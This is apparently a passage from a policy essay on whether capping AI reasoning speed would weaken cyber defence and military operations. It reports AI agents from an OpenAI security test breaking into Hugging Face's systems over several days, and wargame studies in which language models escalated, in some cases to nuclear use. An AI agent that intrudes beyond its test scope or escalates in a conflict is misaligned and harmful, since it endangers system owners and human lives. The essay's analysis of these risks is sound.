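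If the programmer starts the job in the evening and reads the result the next morning, the extra 71 minutes make no difference. Anthropic already charges half price for work that customers send in large batches and do not need back straight away.

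## Cyber defence: whether defenders must match attackers' speed

Criminals and hostile states will not cap their own AI, so a company defending a network has to work out how much harm its own slowness could do. Security specialists disagreed about this in 2026. In June, Joe Slowik of Dataminr, which sells AI-based alerts, told a conference that "human-only solutions are doomed to fail", Infosecurity Magazine reported. In September, Marcus Hutchins (2026), in *Machine Speed is a lie*, dismissed as marketing the claim that only AI can stop today's attackers. Hutchins became known in 2017 for stopping WannaCry, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and locked the files it found. He argues that attackers automated their work long before generative AI, and that preventing attacks works better than reacting to them quickly.

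The two men disagree less than this suggests. Slowik objects to a process in which a human analyst must investigate each intrusion and write a summary. He ended his talk by saying that people would still make the decisions, with help from AI. Hutchins also thinks the usual process is far too slow. Neither discusses speed caps, and a defender could follow Slowik's advice with an AI that works at human pace, unless some stage of an attack requires a faster one.

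The stages of a cyber attack and the response to it have very different time limits. Someone finds a flaw in software and writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break in. The software's maker issues a patch, which closes the flaw once users install it. An intruder who gets in before then spreads to other machines, while the defender tries to contain the intrusion and then investigates it.

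### Finding flaws and writing exploits

Speed matters least to defenders when they are searching for flaws, because a software maker can start before attackers have seen the program. Suppose the maker has 10,000 files to check and a model needs 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each. With 1,000 copies running at the pace of speech, the search takes about 17 hours, compared with 48 minutes at 70 tokens per second. The extra 16 hours hardly matter when the search can be done in the months before release.

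After the release, attackers can search the same program, and one serious flaw may be enough for them. They may not need the best models either. flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, a blog post replying to Hutchins, discusses Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills that Anthropic gave only to approved organisations. The security firm AISLE reproduced Mythos Preview's best-known discovery with all eight open-weight models it tried, which anyone can download and run. One cost eleven cents per million tokens. However, reproducing a known discovery is easier than making it.

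Attackers now seem to exploit newly published flaws much sooner than they used to. The Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp of the security firm Sysdig, tracks the time between a flaw's publication and the first known attack that exploits it. According to Resilient Cyber, the median gap was 771 days in 2018, 84 days in 2021, 6 days in 2023 and 4 hours in 2024. Tom's Hardware reports the mean, which fell from nearly a year in 2021 to just over a day in 2026.

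Other firms get very different numbers. Rapid7 put the mean time to exploit at 28.5 days in 2025, down from 61 (CSO Online, *Patch windows collapse as time-to-exploit accelerates*, 2026). Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated it at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The firms count different flaws and measure from different events. They also all sell security, and alarming numbers help their sales.

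The Clock's trend probably also exaggerates the change. A flaw disclosed in January 2026 cannot yet have gone 771 days before its first attack. If the Clock groups flaws by year of disclosure, the recent years are missing the slow cases, which lowers their averages. But the direction is probably right, since Rapid7's figure also halved in one year.

Defenders have to find out quickly whether a new flaw affects them and what to do about it. Slowik gives the example of React2Shell, a flaw that attackers exploited within hours. He said a human-only team might have needed days to compile a report on how to react, while a team with AI could do it sooner. This is a good argument for using AI, but not for using a very fast one. A model capped at the pace of speech could reason for 20,000 tokens and write a 2,000-word report in just under two hours. That is too slow for a defender who needs the report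 within minutes, but one who would otherwise wait for days would get nearly all the benefit of using AI.

### Patching

Defenders are slowest at installing patches. The median organisation takes about 20 days to test and install one, according to StackHawk, a company that sells software-testing tools. Many companies' rules allow 30 days for critical flaws and 90 for the next most serious. Official deadlines have not been much stricter. A 2021 directive from the US cyber security agency, CISA, normally gave government departments two weeks to fix a newly identified flaw that attackers were known to be using.

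Attackers move sooner than that. CrowdStrike (2026), another security vendor, looked at attacks on flaws with a published proof of concept, a demonstration that an exploit works. In the first half of 2026, 88% of the exploitation it observed of these flaws took place within 48 hours of that publication.

A speed cap would lengthen the 20-day process by only about 0.25%, based on the 71 extra minutes that the coding session above took at the pace of speech. Most of the 20 days goes on testing, waiting for a quiet moment to restart machines, and getting permission. A company that cut the whole process to two hours would notice the cap, but few are close to that.

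Most patches are not urgent. Grimes (2026) notes in *Great Patching Lessons To Learn From The Zero Day Clock* that less than 2% of publicly known flaws are ever exploited. If 1,000 new flaws affect a company in a year, it might face attacks through about 20 of them. It can't know in advance which ones, but it can set a fixed rule to immediately patch any internet-connected machine with a flaw that attackers are already using, and people can take their time over the other patches.

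Faster patching doesn't help if the attack comes before the patch. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks exploits, found that attackers had used almost 30% of the exploited flaws it recorded in 2025 on or before the day the flaw received its public identifier, up from 24% a year earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* includes a warning from VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity that some of these flaws had already appeared in public advisories, so users of the affected software may have had some notice. For the other flaws, defenders have to assume that intruders will get in, and limit the damage they can do.

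### Spread and containment

Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move into other systems after first gaining access. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from about 48 minutes a year earlier. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike's August report describes a criminal group that was stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account. The latest edition of the company's annual threat-hunting report is hard to compare with previous ones because it includes automated attacks that they left out, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

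Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then hand over access to another group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Kutscher explains that the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial break-in. The criminals saved those hours through better preparation rather than faster thinking.

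Hutchins makes a similar point about breakout times, which were already falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He writes that in most networks an ordinary script could find the way from the first machine to complete control. SQL Slammer, a self-copying program from 2003, doubled its number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds, and a language model is slow in comparison. The flyingpenguin post replies that programmers could already use generative AI through GitHub Copilot in June 2021, so Hutchins's pre-AI period ends too late. It also accuses him of trusting CrowdStrike's breakout times while rejecting the same report's claim that attacks by AI-using groups rose 89%.

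Hutchins's claim that attacks run by AI are extremely rare is weaker. He cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in only 3 of 10 attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and undefended. But the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and its results were still improving as the institute let it use more tokens. Real attacks have also been reported. According to flyingpenguin, published logs show that an amateur in Addis Ababa used two commercial AI products to break into at least 14 companies. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion, recorded by Sysdig in May 2026, in which an AI agent apparently did everything after the initial entry and stole a database in under an hour.

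For a company deciding today if it can accept a speed cap on its AI, it makes no difference whether an intruder uses a script or an AI. Either way, the company has about half an hour to respond, and sometimes less than a minute. The cause of the intruder's speed matters more for a shared cap. If breakout times fell mainly because of scripts and better preparation, a limit on AI would not give defenders back the time they lost, even if every criminal obeyed it.

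The usual response takes far longer than half an hour. A security operations centre, the team that watches for alerts, checks that an alert is genuine and declares an incident. Other departments then review it and decide what to do. Hutchins says this can take days, and many break-ins succeed even though the software issued an alert in time. If the final repair takes 30 minutes, an average intruder escapes even when an AI recognises the attack in a millisecond.

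A cap could still make a bad situation worse. Hutchins estimates that current models would take between 20 seconds and 4.5 minutes to process attack data as long as his article, about 8,000 tokens. A model capped at the pace of speech would take 40 minutes, longer than the average breakout. But models normally read much faster than they write. If the cap applied only to writing, a model could give a 150-token verdict in 45 seconds, which is fast enough for the average intruder but too slow for the one who broke out in 27 seconds.

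Defenders can respond to many attacks without an AI's judgment. Intruders commonly copy the passwords and keys stored in a computer's memory, which ordinary users almost never do by accident. Hutchins wants security software to respond by immediately cutting the machine off from the network and locking the account, which most such software can already do. Better still, a Windows feature called Credential Guard keeps these secrets where an intruder on the machine can't read them. Another Windows feature gives each machine its own administrator password, so that one stolen password doesn't unlock them all.

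An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password is harder to catch because nothing looks obviously wrong. Mandiant found that phone calls tricking employees or help desks were behind 11% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025. A fast model might notice that the account is opening files the employee has never opened before and block it within seconds. A strict cap on thinking speed would rule out such a quick response, and this is the best case for Slowik's view in the sequence.

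A defender owns its network, so it can slow down everyone who uses it instead of matching an attacker's speed. For example, it could make any download of more than 1,000 customer records wait half an hour for approval. This would delay honest employees as well as the thief, just as IEX's speed bump delays every trader. The company would not need faster AI, but its staff would have to put up with the wait.

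Some intruders also work slowly. In Mandiant's data, the median dwell time, or how long an intrusion goes unnoticed, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. For espionage, and for North Koreans who had got jobs as IT workers, it was 122 days. Reasoning a few minutes faster would not solve the detection problem of a defender who misses a spy for four months.

### Investigating the intrusion at Hugging Face

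In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cyber security test. Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from between 9 and 13 July, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The company says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems.

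Over the whole four and a half days, the 17,600 actions averaged one every 22 seconds. A person could type commands at that rate, but would have to stop to sleep. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed, but the agents kept trying other routes until some worked. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part. That gives about 25 recovered actions per agent, though the figure is rough because METR and Hugging Face worked from different records. A limit of ten actions an hour for each agent would have allowed all the recovered actions.

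According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack through a combination of suspicious signals, which its monitoring system uses language models to separate from everyday noise. This is evidence that AI helps with detection, although the agents had moved through several internal systems over a weekend before Hugging Face shut them out. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day. Whether the AI takes five seconds or five minutes to raise the alarm makes little difference compared with the two and a half days the agents had, provided that someone answers.

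Hugging Face then used AI agents to go through the attackers' log, rebuild the timeline and work out which passwords and keys the attackers had touched. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Reviewing 17,600 actions by hand at one minute each would take one person more than seven working weeks.

A capped AI could probably have done the investigation too. If each action in the log needs 500 tokens of reasoning, analysing the whole log takes 8.8 million tokens. One copy working at the pace of speech would need 31 days, while 200 copies sharing the work would need less than four hours. If 1% of the work has to be done in sequence, that part adds about seven hours. The whole investigation would take about 11 hours, which would be acceptable if the company had already cut the intruders off.

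It is less clear how far anyone should trust the result. METR also had to delegate much of its analysis to what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents" because there was too much material to read. Slowing the agents down would not have fixed this.

Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. This also avoided sending the stolen passwords in the log to another company. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a model they can run themselves ready before an attack, but it does not regard the episode as an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

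A speed cap that only commercial providers enforced would create the same imbalance. It would slow a victim that rents its models, while an intruder with an open-weight model ran at full speed. The victim could switch to an open-weight model, as Hugging Face did, but then the cap would limit neither side.

The table sets the times for the two sides beside what a defender needs at each stage.

| Stage | Attackers | Defenders | What the defender needs |
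|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Often before a patch exists | Can start before release | Early preparation, which a capped AI can do |
| Writing exploits | From before disclosure to weeks after | Days to assess the danger, or hours with AI | AI help, mostly at human pace |
| Patching | Often within 48 hours of a public demonstration | About 20 days | Fixed fast rules for urgent patches |
| Spread | 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | No time to react in the fastest cases | Barriers set up beforehand |
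| Containment | Data theft within 4 or 5 minutes in some cases | Seconds by rule, up to days by committee | Fixed fast rules, and sometimes fast judgment |
| Investigation | Two and a half days inside Hugging Face | Hours with AI, days without | AI help, with many copies if capped |

### Weighing prevention against speed

Whether prevention beats fast reaction, as Hutchins claims, depends on how much of each a defender can get. *FlipIt* (2013), by van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, introduces a game that can be used to compare the two. An attacker and a defender compete for control of one system. Either can take control at any moment by spending resources, and neither knows who is in control until they move. A defender's move might be to wipe a server and reinstall it with new passwords.

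*BG-FlipIn* (2025) uses a version in which each side moves at fixed intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose the defender resets the system once a day and the attacker retakes it once an hour. After a reset, the attacker's next move comes within an hour, and after 30 minutes on average. The defender therefore controls the system for an average of half an hour a day, or about 2% of the time.

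Now suppose that each attempt has only a 1 in 100 chance of success, independently of the others. The defender is sure to keep the system until the first attempt, and has a 99% chance of keeping it for the hour after that. The chance for the next hour is 0.99², and so on until the next reset. The expected number of hours in control is

0.5 + (0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99²³) + 0.5 × 0.99²⁴ ≈ 21.3,

or about 89% of the day. The defender is still 24 times slower than the attacker.

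If every attack succeeded, the defender would have to reset the system about every 13 minutes to control it 89% of the time through speed alone. The next table gives the defender's share of control for other combinations.

| Attacker tries | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Daily resets | Hourly resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour | 100% | 2% | 50% |
| Every hour | 10% | 36% | 95% |
| Every hour | 1% | 89% | 99.5% |
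| Every minute | 1% | 7% | 75% |

The last row shows the risk to a slow defender. An attacker who tries 60 times as often regains most of the control, even though each attempt is as unlikely to work as before. This is a realistic worry because, according to Hugging Face, AI agents let attackers test more routes and replace failed ones faster.

How much it matters depends on what the 1% means. If 99 out of 100 systems have no flaw that the attacker can use, more attempts won't breach those 99, and the defender controls about 99% of the systems even with daily resets. Credential Guard is closer to this kind of prevention. A filter that catches 99 of 100 suspicious emails is closer to the kind in the table, because the attacker can send more emails.

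Resets also don't need fast AI, because the defender can schedule them. Heather Adkins of Google, one of the supporters quoted on Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories*, says that any machine "should be rebuildable in hours". But a reset is useless if the attacker can return at once through the same flaw or with a stolen password.

The share of time in control is also a poor measure of some losses. With hourly attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, the attacker gets in at least once on about 21% of days and almost certainly within a month. That may be tolerable if the attacker wants to send spam from the server. But if the server holds medical records, four minutes of access is enough to copy them, and resetting the server afterwards won't undo the theft.

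### False alarms and self-inflicted outages

Fast automatic responses can also do damage. RCR Wireless News' *The age of AI warfare* rated the likelihood that AI-driven automatic defence would be effective as "potentially high, currently low", and named false positives as a risk. Very few of the events that might be attacks are attacks. CrowdStrike's threat hunters identify more than 14 million leads a day but send customers only about 36,000 alerts a year, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. That is about one alert for every 142,000 leads, so a system that disconnected a machine for every lead would stop its owner's operations.

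A rule's value depends mostly on how often it is wrong. Suppose that disconnecting a laptop by mistake costs $200 in lost work and that a ransomware attack costs $2 million. A rule against copying passwords from memory that is wrong 20 times a year costs $4,000, and pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by more than 0.2 percentage points. A rule that locks every account with an unusual login might be wrong 100 times a day. At $200 per mistake, it would cost $7.3 million a year, more than the cost of three attacks.

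Hutchins accepts some false alarms because a company can reconnect a laptop but cannot undo a ransomware attack. This argument is convincing for a laptop but less so for a server that controls a hospital's equipment, where a mistaken disconnection may also do permanent harm. An intruder who knows what triggers a disconnection could also cause one on purpose to lock out the company's staff.

CrowdStrike itself caused the best-known outage of this general kind. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows computers an update to help its security software recognise a new attack technique. Customers' machines loaded the update automatically, and a fault in it made them crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected about 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand. The software had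 not mistaken anything for an attack. The damage spread so widely because CrowdStrike delivered a new defensive rule to nearly everyone at once.

CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages. If it had sent the faulty update to 1% of the machines first and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But on that schedule, the other 99% of machines would wait two hours longer for protection against each new attack technique.

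## War: where human decision time is too long

An army cannot undo a mistaken missile launch the way a company can reconnect a laptop that its security software disconnected by mistake. That is a strong reason to let a person decide before a weapon fires. In time-critical defence, however, the attack is over before a person could decide whether to fire, and navies gave that decision to machines decades before language models existed.

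### Seconds to stop a missile

A missile that flies just above the waves stays hidden behind the horizon until it is close to its target. A ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly

4.12 × (√*r* + √*m*) kilometres,

where *r* and *m* are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. For a radar at 20 metres and a missile at 5 metres, this comes to about 27.6 km. A missile flying at 290 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 95 seconds. One flying at 900 metres per second needs 31 seconds.

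The crew has less time than that to decide. Suppose the radar takes 5 seconds to work out where the missile is heading, and the ship's interceptor flies at 900 metres per second and must hit the missile at least 3 km away. Interceptors sometimes miss, so the captain wants enough time to wait 5 seconds to see whether the first has worked and then fire a second.

| | Missile at 290 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
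|---|---|---|
| Time from detection to impact | 95 s | 31 s |
| Time to decide, with one shot | 76 s | 19 s |
| Time to decide, with a second shot in reserve | 65 s | 2 s |

An officer could take up to 19 seconds to approve a single shot at the faster missile. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, a second shot raises the chance of stopping the missile from 70% to 91%, but there is time for it only if the officer decides within two seconds. If four missiles arrive together, the officer has the same two seconds to decide on all of them.

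Warships therefore carry automatic close-in guns. The US Navy's Phalanx, in service since 1980, finds, tracks and shoots at missiles within about 1.5 km, which the faster missile covers in less than two seconds. The US Army uses a version on land against rockets and mortar shells. The crew switches on the automatic mode when it expects an attack, then watches the gun and can stop it.

These guns don't need fast general reasoning. The gun's computer only has to check an object's speed and direction against settings that people chose earlier. In two seconds, GPT-6 Astra would write about 140 tokens at most. Because the gun relies on a fast, fixed rule, a navy could limit its reasoning models to the pace of speech and still keep its guns.

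Slower weapons can also overwhelm a person if there are enough of them. A propeller-driven drone that flies at 50 metres per second and appears on radar 10 km from a base takes 200 seconds to arrive. That is plenty of time for an officer to deal with one drone, but if 100 arrive together, the officer has two seconds for each.

### What US rules allow

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, regulates autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the first version in 2012, according to CNAS (2023), the think tank where he works. The current version keeps the original definition of an autonomous weapon as one that picks its own targets once activated (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

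The directive requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not specify how long that judgment should take. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the department develops them and again before it uses them.

Many automatic defences can skip this review. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the exemption covers operator-supervised systems that intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases or on vehicles and ships with people aboard. The 2012 version of the policy had a similar exemption, and the 2023 version extended it to systems defending drones and robotic vehicles, provided they attack equipment and not people. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn, quoted in Breaking Defense, thought this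 would make it easier to develop an armed robot dog.

The exemption is a useful model for the exceptions a speed cap would need, because it covers supervised defence against equipment and leaves other uses of force under stricter rules. But it could expand as more vehicles qualify for automatic self-defence, and each one takes that defence closer to the enemy, where an interception is more likely to start a fight.

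The latest public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The new version was still not public in late September, according to *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo that draws on Washington Post reporting. So the 2023 text was apparently still in force that autumn, unless the department had replaced it without telling the public.

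The department's January 2026 AI strategy is meant to speed up the adoption of AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. Faster adoption would get new tools to soldiers sooner, but the department could still run those tools slowly.

The military's revised instructions for choosing targets deal more directly with the speed of decisions. Commanders approved the unpublished instructions in April, and Bloomberg later obtained a copy, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The instructions describe a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. They say the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warn against relying too much on AI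 without human oversight, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person always takes part in critical decisions.

On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to plan a separate command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command is still a proposal, and some of the powers Hegseth wants for it may require a new law.

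### The argument that faster decisions win

John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel who devised the OODA (observe, orient, decide, act) loop, argued that a side that gets through the loop faster leaves its opponent reacting to a situation that no longer exists. In 2016, Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would not let machines decide to kill, except where events outpace human reactions. He added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate that decision to machines, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

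Some Chinese officers expect the same pressure. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the analyst Elsa Kania describes Chinese military writing about a point at which combat becomes too fast for human minds and commanders have to leave most decisions to machines. These writers were partly responding to American plans, while Work was worried about rivals such as China, so each side's forecast gives the other a reason to hurry, even if neither wants to be first.

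Simulated air combat offers the clearest evidence that reaction speed can decide a fight. In August 2020, a program built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program had some unfair advantages, since it always knew exactly where the other aircraft was and took head-on shots that safety rules forbid in human training. But when two aircraft circle each other at close range, each side must react to the other's turns within fractions of a second, and a pilot who waits half a second loses position each time.

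The winning program could only fly and shoot. A person could still have decided whether to fight at all, a decision that usually comes earlier, when there is more time. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h towards a truck 10 km away. The flight takes six minutes, so an operator who needs 30 seconds to approve the attack can do so during the flight without delaying it. The approval would cause a delay only if the truck came into view in the last few hundred metres.

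Speed also matters less if the faster side has misunderstood the situation. Boyd considered orientation, the step in which people make sense of what they observe, the most important part of the loop. The Cipher Brief essay favours faster decisions in cyber defence, but it says that autonomous decisions to kill raise questions "we are not ready to answer".

### How fast systems could start a war

Scharre, who drafted the rules for these weapons, is also one of the best-known critics of using them at full speed. In *Army of None* (2018), he warns of a "flash war", a conflict that opposing automatic systems start or widen before anyone can intervene. He takes the idea from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the main US share indices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within the hour.

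A five-second pause helped to end the crash. The exchange's computers automatically stopped trading in one heavily traded futures contract, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. The pause worked because it applied to every trader in that contract. Scharre points out that two armies have no equivalent of the exchange that could stop them both. Still, one army can sometimes end the firing by stopping first, if the enemy's systems fire only when fired at.

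In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer argue that opposing autonomous weapons could interact in ways neither side expects. Each side can test its own weapons thoroughly, but it can't test how they interact with the enemy's, because both sides keep their software secret. If one system mistook a reflection of the sun for the flame of a rocket, it could set off an exchange of fire that neither side had planned.

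In a hypothetical crisis, two fleets of 50 ships face each other, and each ship's system mistakes something harmless for an attack once every 10,000 hours. One ship would have a false alarm about every 14 months, but the 100 ships together would have one every 100 hours, or about every four days.

If the systems shoot only at the supposed missile, most of these errors only waste ammunition. But if they also fire at the ship they identify as its source, the other fleet comes under a real attack, and its systems correctly fire back. If an officer must approve any shot at a ship and catches 99 out of 100 errors, the fleets exchange fire by mistake about once in 14 months of constant confrontation, instead of once every four days.

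A navy gets much of this benefit even if only its own officers have to approve such shots. Its ships then almost never start an exchange by mistake, though the other fleet's ships still fire on it about once every eight days. If its ships survive the first shots, its officers can ask what is going on before they fire back.

A cap is therefore most useful for counterattacks and most dangerous for interception. A ship that delays intercepting a missile may sink, so *l*, the loss from being slower in the earlier two-party game, is enormous. A ship that waits before firing at another ship also takes a risk, but an accidental war would do great harm to its own side, so *h* may be high enough to justify a human decision whatever the rival does.

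In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Michael Horowitz describes another way speed could cause a war. A government that fears losing a war very quickly has a stronger reason to strike first. Suppose it would suffer a loss of 40 if it struck first, because that would start a war, and a loss of 90 if it were hit by a surprise attack. It loses less on average by waiting as long as it thinks the chance of an attack is below 40/90, or about 44%.

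Automatic defences can reduce this pressure. If fast interceptors lower the government's loss from a surprise attack to 60, it can wait until it thinks the chance of one is 67%, which may give its leaders more time to think. But interceptors also protect the government from retaliation when it strikes first. If they also lower its loss from striking first from 40 to 20, the threshold falls to 33%, making the crisis more dangerous than it was without them.

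### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in 2003

Automatic air defence has already killed people on its own side. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery received no signal identifying the Tornado as friendly and had poor contact with its headquarters. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

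The next day, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked onto his aircraft. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. According to Scharre, the crew in charge had ordered the launchers to be made ready after the computer showed an incoming missile that did not exist. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

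In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's performance. Patriots had intercepted nine ballistic missiles in the war, so two of their eleven kills were the friendly aircraft. The board noted that coalition aircraft had flown 41,000 missions over an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been 2.5 million chances for error, and an error rate of one in a million would have led to an expected two or three mistaken shots.

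The board found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended more human involvement. But in the Tornado's case a person did have a minute to decide, and decided wrongly because nearly all the information came from the computer. A longer delay would have helped only if the operators had used it to call someone who knew where the Tornado was. If the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the operators.

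People also make such mistakes when the computer is right. In July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had several minutes after the airliner took off. The ship's computer correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but sailors under stress reported that it was descending towards them. A speed limit on machines would not have prevented this, though a calmer crew with more time might have read the screen correctly.

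### Crises on paper and in simulation

No two countries have fought a war in which autonomous systems made most of the decisions, so researchers use wargames to study how one might unfold. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues at the RAND Corporation describe a wargame in which China faced the United States and its allies in a future crisis, and both sides had widespread autonomous systems. They concluded that the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. Machines also seemed worse than people at recognising signals that an opponent wanted to de-escalate.

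This only weakly supports Scharre's fear, because the researchers decided beforehand how the imagined machines would behave, and one game cannot show how often a crisis would go this way. The game does show a mechanism that more time could interrupt, since a person who recognises a conciliatory signal still needs a chance to act on it.

Later studies let language models make the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues tested five models as leaders of simulated countries. In each run, copies of one model led eight countries for 14 turns and chose from 27 actions, which ranged from negotiation to a nuclear attack. All five models escalated at least sometimes, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and sudden jumps in escalation were hard to predict.

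*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models made many of the same choices as the experts but differed in aggressiveness and strategy. They were also poor at imitating different kinds of people, and describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

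The worry also applies to newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against one another as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached.

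None of these three studies changed how fast the models thought, so they are evidence about judgment, not speed. They still matter for the value of a cap, because people would lose less by letting models act quickly if the models gave reliably cautious advice. As it is, someone should have time to reject a bad recommendation. Researchers could test the effect of speed by giving human supervisors ten seconds, ten minutes or a day to review the same model's decisions and counting how often each group stopped an escalation.

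### Faster thinking, more targets or a better connection

Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons* cites a Washington Post report that the US military used Anthropic's AI in attacks on nearly 1,000 targets during the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. That averages about one target every 86 seconds, but each decision can take longer if many people and programs work at the same time.

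Suppose an AI writes a file of 2,000 tokens on each target. One copy at 71 tokens per second would take almost eight hours to write 1,000 files, while 1,000 copies, each writing at the pace of speech, would finish in ten minutes. The gain here comes from throughput, so a cap on each copy's thinking speed would hardly reduce it.

Earlier evidence also suggests that AI increases how much each person can process. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University describes exercises in which a US Army unit used Maven, a targeting system with AI tools. About 20 people did work comparable to that of some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven also brings data from many sources into one place, so it is hard to tell how much of the reduction in staff came from AI.

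Human review becomes the slowest step. If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day requires 250 people working eight-hour shifts. An army that does not want to employ them can check fewer targets or spend less time on each. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a target. Israel's military disputed the account of how it used the system. If the report is accurate, a person approved each decision in those cases but had no time to make it independently.

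A useful limit would therefore set a minimum time for review or a maximum number of targets per reviewer. But Fakti.bg reports that, at UN weapons talks in September, American and Russian diplomats removed a requirement that a person check certain targets identified by AI.

AI can help with the checking too. NDTV mentions experts who hope that automatic comparisons with public maps could alert reviewers to anomalies. The article also describes a strike on a school beside a naval base in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon is investigating the strike. Whatever it finds, slow copies of an AI could work in parallel to compare a list of planned targets with a map. At the pace of speech, a 200-token check takes about a minute.

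In Ukraine, drones that steer themselves have brought a different advantage, which is resistance to jamming. Most small attack drones need a radio link to their pilot, and jamming often breaks it shortly before the drone reaches its target. With automatic guidance, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and the drone then follows that target's image by itself. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs between one and two drones for each hit instead of almost seven.

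This gain comes mainly from resistance to jamming. Both armies get a similar benefit from drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which no radio signal can jam. A person flies these drones all the way to the target. The image tracker has to react quickly, but it only follows what the pilot selected, so a cap on general reasoning would not affect it.

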